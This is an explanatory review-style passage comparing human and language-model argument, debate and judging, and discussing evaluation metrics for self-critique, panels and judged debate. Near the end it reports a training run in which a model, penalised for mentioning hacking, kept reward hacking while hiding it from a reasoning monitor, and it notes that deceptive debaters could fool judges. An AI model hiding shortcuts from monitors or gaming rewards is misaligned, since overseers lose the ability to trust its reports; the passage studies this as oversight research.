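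Tsui found a close parallel in models, the "self-correction blind spot", but its cause is probably different. People have reasons to defend what they have said, while the blind spot seems to come from the models' training examples. Presenting the text as someone else's also seems to help models less than people, since the models still corrected few of the errors they had actually made.

### Majorities and dissenters

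Groups can also suppress a right answer. Solomon Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) reported experiments in which one student sat among actors, and everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. In 12 of 18 rounds, the actors all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students went along with them about 37% of the time, although people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of the students never gave in. In a related experiment, a single ally who gave the right answer cut errors to about a quarter of what they were without one. Rod Bond and Peter Smith analysed 133 such experiments in *Culture and Conformity* (1996) and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s.

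An ally helped Asch's students far more than a correct peer helped the copies of GPT-4o. But the students could see which line was right, while GPT-4o was answering questions it was unsure about. Models also switch answers at such different rates that no single figure can show whether they conform more than people.

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared this with real disagreement in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). They tried three versions of the role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. Someone who really disagreed stimulated more and better thinking than any of the three versions did. Perhaps listeners find an assigned argument easier to dismiss, since they don't have to ask why anyone would believe it.

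A model instructed to attack every answer is a devil's advocate. Qian's instructed opponents rarely changed another model's choice, even though that model couldn't have known about the instruction, so hiding the assignment isn't enough to make a devil's advocate persuasive to models.

### Courts, journals and rival scientists

People have built institutions to make disagreement more useful than it is in ordinary conversation. In a trial, a lawyer cross-examines the other side's witnesses, a practice the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Other parts of the legal system support the questioning. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, a written record lets the lawyer confront them with their earlier statements, and documents and other witnesses provide independent evidence.

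Pressure without evidence can lead people to abandon accurate answers. In a 2003 experiment, Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne cross-examined five- and six-year-olds about an event the children had taken part in. Most of the children changed at least one answer, and they changed accurate answers as well as inaccurate ones. Something similar happens when a user asks a model "Are you sure?"

Barnes and colleagues designed a form of cross-examination for models in which an earlier copy of the debater has to explain what a claim meant. This provides a kind of record but no independent evidence, and the copy, unlike a person, has no career or freedom to lose.

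In scientific peer review, an editor asks specialists to assess a paper separately. The authors usually have to answer each objection, and the editor decides whether the answers are good enough. Editors learn which reviewers to trust, and other scientists can later repeat the work. Still, reviewers miss a great deal. In a study published in 1998, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn planted eight weaknesses in a medical paper, and reviewers found two on average. Claude Opus 4.6 found about the same share of the planted errors in Song's test, though the texts and errors were very different. Much of the value of peer review may therefore come from the rest of the process rather than from any individual review.

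Adversarial collaboration goes further, because opponents design or analyse a study together. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. Their paper, *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), reported that happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest people, roughly a fifth of the total. To find this, they had to analyse the data in a new way rather than keep arguing about the published averages.

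A developer can use a prompt to assign sides and set the order of turns, add software that records concessions, and give the models different evidence, such as a town's accounts for one and its suppliers' invoices for the other. It is harder to give a model a stake in being right. A reward in training comes closest, but in judged debate the reward goes to whichever debater convinces the judge, so a debater benefits from an error the judge doesn't notice. A scientist whose error gets past reviewers can still lose their reputation years later, although people may also defend a mistake to protect their reputation.

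### The argumentative theory tested on models

Pecher's master's dissertation at the University of Bath, *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), applies Mercier and Sperber's theory to models. Four models, with 3 billion to 675 billion parameters, answered 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Each then criticised the others' answers, with instructions to point out errors, and revised its own. They did this for four rounds, and Pecher repeated the experiment three times.

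The scores rose and moved closer together. When each model revised its answers alone, the scores hardly changed. When the critics supplied irrelevant text, the larger models held steady and the smaller ones got worse. Groups of four identical models didn't improve either, whether small, medium or large. Pecher concludes that models need diverse opponents, as the theory predicts, and that arguing may be better than reasoning alone for any kind of reasoner.

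Counting answers could explain much of this. The theorem of Choi and colleagues implies that identical copies that only count answers gain nothing on average, while weak models improve by reading stronger ones. To rule this explanation out, Pecher would have had to show the models one another's answers without the criticism. The irrelevant text can't rule it out because it contains neither answers nor reasons.

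The results on ten of the questions are also consistent with counting. In Pecher's table, the models gave 14 more right answers out of 160 in the discussion rounds than when they revised alone. The three smaller models gained 21 right answers between them, and the largest lost seven. Pecher takes the overall gain as a sign that models, like people, evaluate arguments more carefully than they produce them. But the gain doesn't show whether a model judges another's argument more strictly than its own, which the experiment with disguised arguments measured in people.

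Pecher also found that models were right about 90% of the time after a criticism that supported the right answer and 53% of the time after one that didn't. Easy questions would produce both good criticism and right answers, so this doesn't show that the criticism caused the right answers. Pecher ran no significance tests because there were so few repetitions, and calls the results suggestive.

In the transcripts, the models made some mistakes that people also make. Models that had been right switched to wrong answers when the majority was wrong, and when a question depended on remembering an exact quotation, the models failed to address one another's arguments. In a stranger failure, Qwen3 Coder several times convinced the whole group that Mistral Large was another Qwen3 Coder, although the record of the debate named each speaker. People seldom lose track of who is speaking, and they use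 what they know about a speaker to decide how far to trust an argument.

### Replies to attacks on character

Political debates are often about whether the speaker can be trusted. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) uses 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked the other's character. Five models replied to the same attacks, either as a generic debater or in the role of the attacked candidate.

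They sorted the replies into three types. If a candidate says that Hillary Clinton lacks the stamina to be president, Clinton can rebut the claim by citing her travels as secretary of state, undercut it by denying that it supports the conclusion, or counterattack by calling her opponent a corrupt liar.

| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack on character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
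| Five models as generic debaters, average | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Five models as the candidate, average | 76% | 7% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro as the candidate | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as the candidate | 91% | 7% | 2% |

Gajewska and colleagues consider the shortage of counterattacks a weakness, because an audience may reasonably doubt a claim from someone it can't trust. They add that the models' attacks were often crude. For example, when Grok played Donald Trump, it answered a charge about embarrassing women with insults about a beauty queen's weight.

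But the models' habit is better for finding errors. Calling an opponent a liar doesn't show whether Clinton has stamina, so it leaves the objection unanswered. A speaker's character is relevant when the audience has to trust what they say, as with a witness, but even then a specific reason for distrust is more useful than an insult. The people in this comparison are also presidential candidates on television, who have more to gain from a counterattack than most people do.

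### Essays on the same question

Whether people find an error depends partly on how many different arguments come up. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and models on the same public questions. The human essays included 1,039 short ones from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. Five models, from the makers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax, wrote 23,381 essays.

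In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, in that no one else in the same debate made substantially the same argument. When the researchers took one representative argument from each model, only 3.4% were unique. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers agreed, but others wrote about suburban life, religious purification or what counts as clean in different cultures. The gap probably overstates how much ordinary people differ, because editors invited the writers and had good reason to choose people with different views.

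The essays also differed in how they developed an argument. Kim and colleagues labelled each paragraph by its role and counted how often one role followed another.

| Next paragraph | *Times*, people | *Times*, models | *Boston Review*, people | *Boston Review*, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More support after support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| A proposal after support | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |
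| More rebuttal after rebuttal | 21.2% | 10.9% | 32.4% | 52.0% |

In both publications, people supported a claim for longer, and models moved sooner to saying what should be done. The pattern for rebuttal was not consistent. In the short essays, models continued a rebuttal into the next paragraph about half as often as people, but in the long essays they did so much more often. The *Times* result alone would wrongly suggest that models generally don't persist in rebuttal. None of these essays had an opponent who could reply, so they show how writers plan an argument but not how they defend it.

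### Debating to win and arguing with a user

Models can match people in formal debating. For *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2025), Zhang, Yang and colleagues built a system from 2024 models in which one agent searched for evidence, one planned, one wrote the speeches and one reviewed them. They entered it in a competition of 200 debates in Chinese with simpler systems and ten experienced human debaters, who had two days to prepare for each topic. Based on separate rankings by an automatic judge and by three experienced human judges, they rated the best version of their system as comparable to the human debaters.

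The debaters had to persuade the judges, whichever side they were on. Skill at persuasion helps a critic that has found a real error, but it also makes a critic more dangerous when it has found none. The reviewing agent made the speeches look more as if a team had argued over them, but its job was to improve one side's case, not to question whether that side was right.

Musi and colleagues want models to make users think by arguing with them. Their "reasonable parrots" take four roles. The Socratic parrot questions the user's starting points, the Cynical parrot attacks the user's arguments, the Eclectic parrot suggests alternatives, and the Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies. The user decides when to stop.

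They tried the idea with the child who wants a new smartphone. When the child said that all their friends had one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the role of the Aristotelian parrot, identified an appeal to popularity and asked how a newer phone would help the child's education or safety. Claude and ChatGPT-4 Turbo used all four roles, but Llama 3.1 used only two. The responses with roles were better than the one-sided list of persuasive tactics that ChatGPT had given without them.

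Musi and colleagues present a sketch and didn't measure whether users reasoned better. The findings on devil's advocates give some reason to doubt that they would, since all four parrots play assigned parts. The parrots' questions may still help, because the user can answer one such as "Why do you need it?" with a reason that the model lacks. That makes the user a source of new evidence, which a panel of identical models doesn't have.

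### Where the differences come from

Companies train models to be helpful, harmless and pleasant to talk to, which could explain why models take strong positions less often than people do and attack less. In the *Times* debates that had two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. Gajewska and colleagues attribute the shortage of character attacks to safety training, but they didn't test this, which would require comparing the same models before and after such training. The large difference between Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini shows at least that a commercial model doesn't have to avoid character attacks.

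Kim and colleagues found a more specific way that training might narrow models' arguments. They had six automatic evaluators compare essays that made common arguments with essays that made unique ones. All six, including two reward models trained on human preferences, favoured the common arguments, though one evaluator's preference among the human-written essays was too weak to rule out chance. Using such reward models in training would push a model towards common arguments. The researchers didn't train any models this way, so how much this contributes to the narrowing is unknown.

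Training models to be agreeable does not explain well why some arguments never come up. When Kim and colleagues asked the models for varied essays, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. Much of the sameness is therefore a default that a prompt can change. But each model still produced only about half of the different main arguments that people had made, and many of its new ones matched nothing people had written. Even together, the five models missed about a third of the arguments that only one person had made. The models' supporting points were also more general, while people more often named a particular case, such as the flood protection that failed in Hurricane Sandy. The models came from five companies, so similar training data is a likely cause, though similar training methods could have the same effect.

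The rules of the exchange explain other differences. In face-to-face groups, people can interrupt, ask what a claim means and try a different explanation when the first fails. In many panels of models, all participants revise at once and none has to answer an objection. People also do worse under such limits. A single printed argument persuaded 39% of those with the wrong answer to the puzzle about Paul and Linda, but a correct member persuaded every group in the analysis of the face-to-face experiment.

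To separate these causes, researchers would have to give people and models the same problems, arguments and opportunities to reply. They could start with the altered puzzle, using new names and relationships so that models can't rely on having seen the answer in training. If models often accepted the valid argument but almost never accepted the same words in a puzzle where they no longer applied, that would be good evidence that their answers depended on the reasons given.

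## How these methods are evaluated

Studies of self-critique, panel discussion and judged debate usually report how often the final answer is right. If that share rises from 70% to 75%, the models may have found and resolved contradictions, but they may also have found none and done better on a second attempt, or adopted a majority answer that happened to be right. A single accuracy figure therefore doesn't separate whether the procedure finds contradictions, whether it improves the final answer, and whether the models' reasons caused any improvement.

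The third question has a simple measure but few results. A consistency filter gives the same outcome whatever reasons come with the answers. To test for this, an experimenter can keep the answers fixed, replace good reasons with equally fluent bad ones, and calculate

Δ = P(right outcome | good reasons) − P(right outcome | bad reasons).

A pure filter scores zero. Hao and colleagues didn't make this swap with their copies of GPT-4o. The closest they came was adding the peers' reasoning to the peers' answers, which increased harmful switches about as much as helpful ones.

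### Planted contradictions

To measure how many contradictions a model misses, researchers have to know how many there are, so they often plant them. ContraDoc, a test set from 2024, has 449 documents with a planted contradiction and 442 without. The documents are news articles, encyclopedia entries and stories, averaging about 38 sentences. One describes a novel as the result of a promise to a dying man, and later as the result of a bet between two friends.

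*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and several "decision models", which return a verdict with a probability instead of text, on these documents. The last column below is calculated from the models' error rates, for a collection in which only 5% of the documents contain a contradiction.

| Model | Contradictions missed | Sound documents flagged | Alarms that would be real |
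|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 31% | 13% | 22% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 45% | 5% | 37% |
| Liquid AI's d1 | 81% | 2% | 33% |

On the test, where half the documents contain a contradiction, about 84% of the documents GPT-6 Sol flagged did contain one. If only 50 of 1,000 documents contained a contradiction, it would find about two thirds of them but also flag more than 120 documents without one. A person checking the flagged documents would spend most of their effort on false alarms. If a program automatically revised every flagged answer, each false alarm could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

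Detection rates also depend on how researchers plant the contradictions. Perplexity's model found 91% of the contradictions made by inserting a sentence but only 32% of those made by replacing one. An inserted sentence is probably next to the statement it contradicts, while a replacement may conflict only with what other passages imply. The contradiction in the library answer is more like one made by replacement, since no two sentences in the answer contradict each other outright.

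Contradictions that occur naturally may be even harder to find than planted ones. GPT-6 Sol missed 63% of those that annotators had marked in a set of step-by-step solutions. The comparison with planted contradictions is loose, because the annotators' label also covered incoherent reasoning and applied to only 89 solutions.

A correct alarm is of little use if the model can't show where the problem is. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, therefore score the sentences a model quotes as evidence. If E is the set of inconsistent sentences in the answer key and Q the set the model quotes, then

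evidence precision = |E ∩ Q| / |Q| and evidence recall = |E ∩ Q| / |E|.

A stricter measure, the evidence hit, is 1 if the model quotes every inconsistent sentence and 0 otherwise. Suppose a document has two inconsistent sentences and the model quotes five sentences, including one of the two. Its precision is 20%, its recall is 50%, and it scores no hit. If the document had 38 sentences and the model quoted all of them, it would score a hit with perfect recall, but its precision would be only about 5%.

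The overall hit rate is the share of contradictory documents the model flags, multiplied by the share of those in which it quotes the right sentence. A model that flags 69% of contradictory documents and quotes the right sentence in 80% of those locates only 55% of the contradictions. ContraDoc's answer key is lenient because it lists only the planted sentence. A contradiction involves at least two statements, and a reader needs to see both to check it.

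Tan and colleagues also tried ways to improve the quotations. The best was to delete the sentences the model had quoted, ask again until it reported no inconsistency, and then have it review everything it had collected. This worked for GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, both from 2024. With self-critique, Llama raised fewer false alarms but missed many more of the contradictions, so a study that measured only false alarms would have shown an improvement.

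### How good a judge is

In judged debate, checking whether the final answer is better means checking the judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge reads 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

In this confusion table, the judge correctly accepts 66 of 100 answers and correctly rejects 9, which gives an accuracy of 75%. However, it catches only 9 of the 30 errors, and a judge that accepted every answer would be 70% accurate.

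Macro-F1 exposes this weakness by scoring the two kinds of answer separately. For right answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, 66/87 = 0.76, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, 66/70 = 0.94. F1 combines them as

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.84. For wrong answers, precision is 9/13 = 0.69, recall is 9/30 = 0.30, and F1 is 0.42. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, about 0.63.

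The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. The formula multiplies the two correct cells of the table, subtracts the product of the two incorrect cells, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

(66 × 9 − 21 × 4) / √(70 × 30 × 87 × 13) ≈ 0.33.

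A stricter judge can have the same accuracy and be much more useful for finding errors.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Errors caught | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 66 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 75% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| A stricter judge | 50 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 75% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Accepts everything | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 0.41 | 0 |

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with the solver, and a judge that defaults to one verdict can still score well on accuracy. They also argue that, in training, a judge that accepts a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while one that rejects a right answer only withholds a reward. For someone who reads the answers, how much each mistake matters depends on what the answers are used for. The stricter judge rejects 20 right answers, which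 may be acceptable for a medical dose but not for routine correspondence.

None of these scores shows whether the judge had a good reason for its verdict. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It uses pairs of conversations about the same document, one of which has a single planted flaw. One of the seven types of flaw is self-contradiction, where a later turn contradicts an earlier correct claim. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation and identifies both the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. With five turns, random guessing would succeed about once in 70 tries, compared with once in two if the judge only had to pick the better conversation.

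Weak judges tended to label every kind of flaw as evasion, which their verdicts alone would not have revealed. However, dropping the requirement to name the type of flaw left the ranking of the 21 judges almost unchanged. Naming the right flaw shows that a judge can detect it, but the judge might still have picked the conversation for another reason and looked for a flaw afterwards.

### Measuring improvement against a floor and a ceiling

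A gain of five points can be large or small, depending on how much room there was. The share of the performance gap recovered expresses this as

(result with the procedure − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is usually the weaker model's performance alone, and the ceiling is either the stronger model's performance or the performance that training on correct answers would produce. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic recovered 45% of the gap between floor and ceiling, where the floor was training on the judge's votes alone.

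The percentage of the gap recovered depends heavily on the judge's score alone and the debater's score. In the pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the Gemini judge solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone and the debater solved 62.5%. On code, the gpt-oss judge solved 59.0% alone and the debater solved 67.7%. A procedure that raised both judges' scores by five percentage points would recover 10% of the first gap and 57% of the second. Papers should therefore always report the raw scores with the percentage.

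*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues against using the judge's accuracy to evaluate these procedures at all. Its example is a judge that believes whatever a model tells it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate. It would still provide no oversight, because it would believe the model even if the model started lying.

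Their alternative is the agent score difference. The experimenter has a model argue once for the true answer and once for a false one, and records how strongly the judge believes the model each time. If these probabilities are p for the true answer and q for the false one, the score is

log p − log q.

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the score is about 0.29, so honesty works slightly better than lying. For the judge that accepts every claim, both probabilities are 1 and the score is zero. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations.

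In a small test, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 school mathematics problems, with models from 2024 as the agents and GPT-4o mini as the judge. They scored the results with a variant that simplifies to 2(p − q), which avoids infinite values when a probability is zero. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, while consultancy, in which the judge could question a single adviser, scored between 0.28 and 0.37. But a judge that ignored the agents scored 1.24, because it gave more credit to the agent whose answer it already rated more likely. By this measure, the debaters' arguments added less than 0.2. The score difference shows whether agents do better by being honest, but it can't show by itself whether the judge used their arguments.

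The liars in this test were also ordinary models told to argue for a false answer. A model that deceives for its own ends might argue for it more convincingly. An average can also hide rare failures, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well.

### Known answers standing in for unknown ones

All these measures require known correct answers, but developers most want to use the procedures on questions without an answer key. Programming problems and logic puzzles are convenient substitutes, but objections to them are easier to check. A critic can refute a program with one input on which it fails, whereas an objection to a policy report may depend on how much weight to give two conflicting studies, which no single test can settle. Elasky and colleagues call the transfer from code and logic to such subjects a hypothesis, not a finding.

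One partial solution is "sandwiching", which Elasky and colleagues trace to Ajeya Cotra's work in 2021. Non-experts judge the answers with a model's help, and researchers compare their judgments with those of experts, which the non-experts don't see. This works only where experts exist and agree. Researchers can also plant errors, such as a false sum in a report, even when the report has no single correct version. They can then test whether the procedure finds errors of that kind, but the model's own errors may be different.

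### Models as graders of arguments

When there is no answer key, researchers often have another model grade the arguments. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested this grading against a formal theory. Like Dung's method, the theory maps which arguments attack which, but it also includes support and gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. Every argument starts at 0.5. Supporters raise its strength and attackers lower it, and stronger attackers lower it more.

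If an argument has attackers but no supporters, its strength is 0.5 multiplied by (1 − s) for each attacker of strength s. In the library case, A (the breakdown leaves out the e-book licences) attacks B (the total must be wrong), and B attacks C (the town spends $4.2 million). Nothing attacks A, so its strength stays at 0.5. B's strength is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and C's is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. The ranking from strongest to weakest is A, C, B, which is consistent with Dung's result that A and C are accepted and B is rejected.

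Sanayei and colleagues asked four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, to rank the arguments in debates by strength. The models read each debate as a plain list of arguments, without the map. The researchers then compared the models' rankings with the theory's using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. On 19 short debates from the website Debatepedia, the average correlation was 0.11 with simple instructions and 0.46 when the models saw worked examples and reasoned step by step. On the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the best method averaged 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, 0.28 for the act with 33, and 0.33 for the act with 39.

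These are poor results for a grader, and longer debates made them worse. But the standard is questionable. Because every argument starts at 0.5, a silly argument that nobody attacked outranks a good one that drew an objection, and a model that ranked the silly argument lower would lose marks. The test shows that these models didn't reproduce the theory's ranking, which is not quite the same as judging arguments badly. It also didn't include the much stronger models of late 2026.

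Newer graders can also have an advantage when they judge text they wrote themselves. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations for RankJudge, and ranked second as a judge of them. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept nearly the same order. A study in which one model writes the arguments, plants the errors and grades the outcome could therefore overstate that model's skill as a judge, because the material is familiar to it.

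### Unequal budgets and leaked answers

A method that calls a model ten times should be compared with another that also makes ten calls. Researchers still have to decide what to hold equal, because two methods that produce the same amount of writing can use very different numbers of tokens, as the tests of panel discussion showed. Money is often the most practical unit. On the contradiction tests, Perplexity's decision model cost less than 1% of what Liu and colleagues paid for GPT-6 Sol. A fair report would plot accuracy against cost, so that readers can see how accurate a simpler method is for the same price.

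Checking with more models doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues combined three decision models in two ways, by majority vote and by passing a document to the next model when the first was unsure. Passing on uncertain cases improved detection of factual errors. For internal contradictions, it never beat the best single model, and voting did worse than that model. The three models' errors overlapped most on this task, so a second model often repeated the first one's mistake.

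Another difficulty is that public test sets end up on websites and in code repositories, and developers may collect them as training data. A model can then recall an answer it appears to have worked out. Sanayei and colleagues suspected this when some models ranked the arguments unusually well. ContraDoc is also old enough that GPT-6 Sol may have seen it in training, so the model's 31% miss rate may understate how often it misses contradictions in unfamiliar documents.

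Tang and colleagues reduce the risk by generating their test automatically, so they can replace all the conversations when necessary, but some of the labels are unreliable. Of 1,200 generated pairs, 652 passed the checks, and the pairs that judges found hardest were the most likely to have a faulty label. Removing these pairs makes the labels more reliable but also removes some of the cases that best separate strong judges. New conversations from the same generator may also share patterns that a model can learn.

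### When a check becomes a training target

A measure can stop working once developers train a model to do well on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an example involving reward hacking, a related problem in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% rarer, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

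Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

This result is only an analogy for contradiction checks, because Google's penalty applied to talk of shortcuts rather than to conflicting statements. It also comes from one small run. But a similar failure could occur if a developer rewards a model whenever a detector finds no contradiction, since the model can earn the reward either by correcting its mistakes or by making fewer definite claims. It might learn to write that the town spends "several million dollars" on its libraries, mostly on staff and buildings. That answer is too vague for any sum to contradict, and it would tell the resident less than the faulty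 answer did.

Gorbett and colleagues found that models trained to give consistent answers to opposing questions still made errors that the consistency check could no longer detect. A developer can guard against this by keeping at least one detector out of training and by counting correct claims as well as contradictions.

### A study that could tell reasons from filtering

A study designed to separate reasoned disagreement from consistency filtering would need the following:

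1. **New problems in matched pairs.** The same argument is valid in one problem and invalid in the other, as in the altered puzzle about Paul and Linda. Researchers write the problems after the models' training has ended, and an answer key scores the results, so no model has to grade them.
2. **Stored first answers.** Every model answers alone before it sees anything else.
3. **Random assignment from the same starting point.** The model reconsiders alone, sees another answer without reasons, sees it with valid reasons, or sees it with invalid reasons of the same length and tone. The number of peers who give that answer varies separately. Every condition has the same token budget.
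4. **The same swap in all three procedures.** Researchers replace the critique in self-critique, the peers' reasons in a panel discussion, and the critic's speech in a judged debate.
5. **Cases where the answer should not change.** Two reasons each justify the answer, and the experimenter withdraws one.
6. **A test of concessions.** Several turns later, the model gets a question that depends on something it conceded. It passes if it sticks to the concession or openly withdraws it.
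7. **A complete count.** Unreadable responses count as failures, so that difficult cases don't drop out of the results. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% right would take about 1,500 cases per condition, for an 80% chance of success.

The most informative cases have one peer with valid reasons for the right answer and several others that give the same wrong answer. If models follow the majority in these cases, and do so just as often when the lone peer's reasons are invalid, the procedure is filtering out minority answers regardless of the reasons given. If models side with the lone peer mainly when its reasons are valid, they are deciding based on the reasons.
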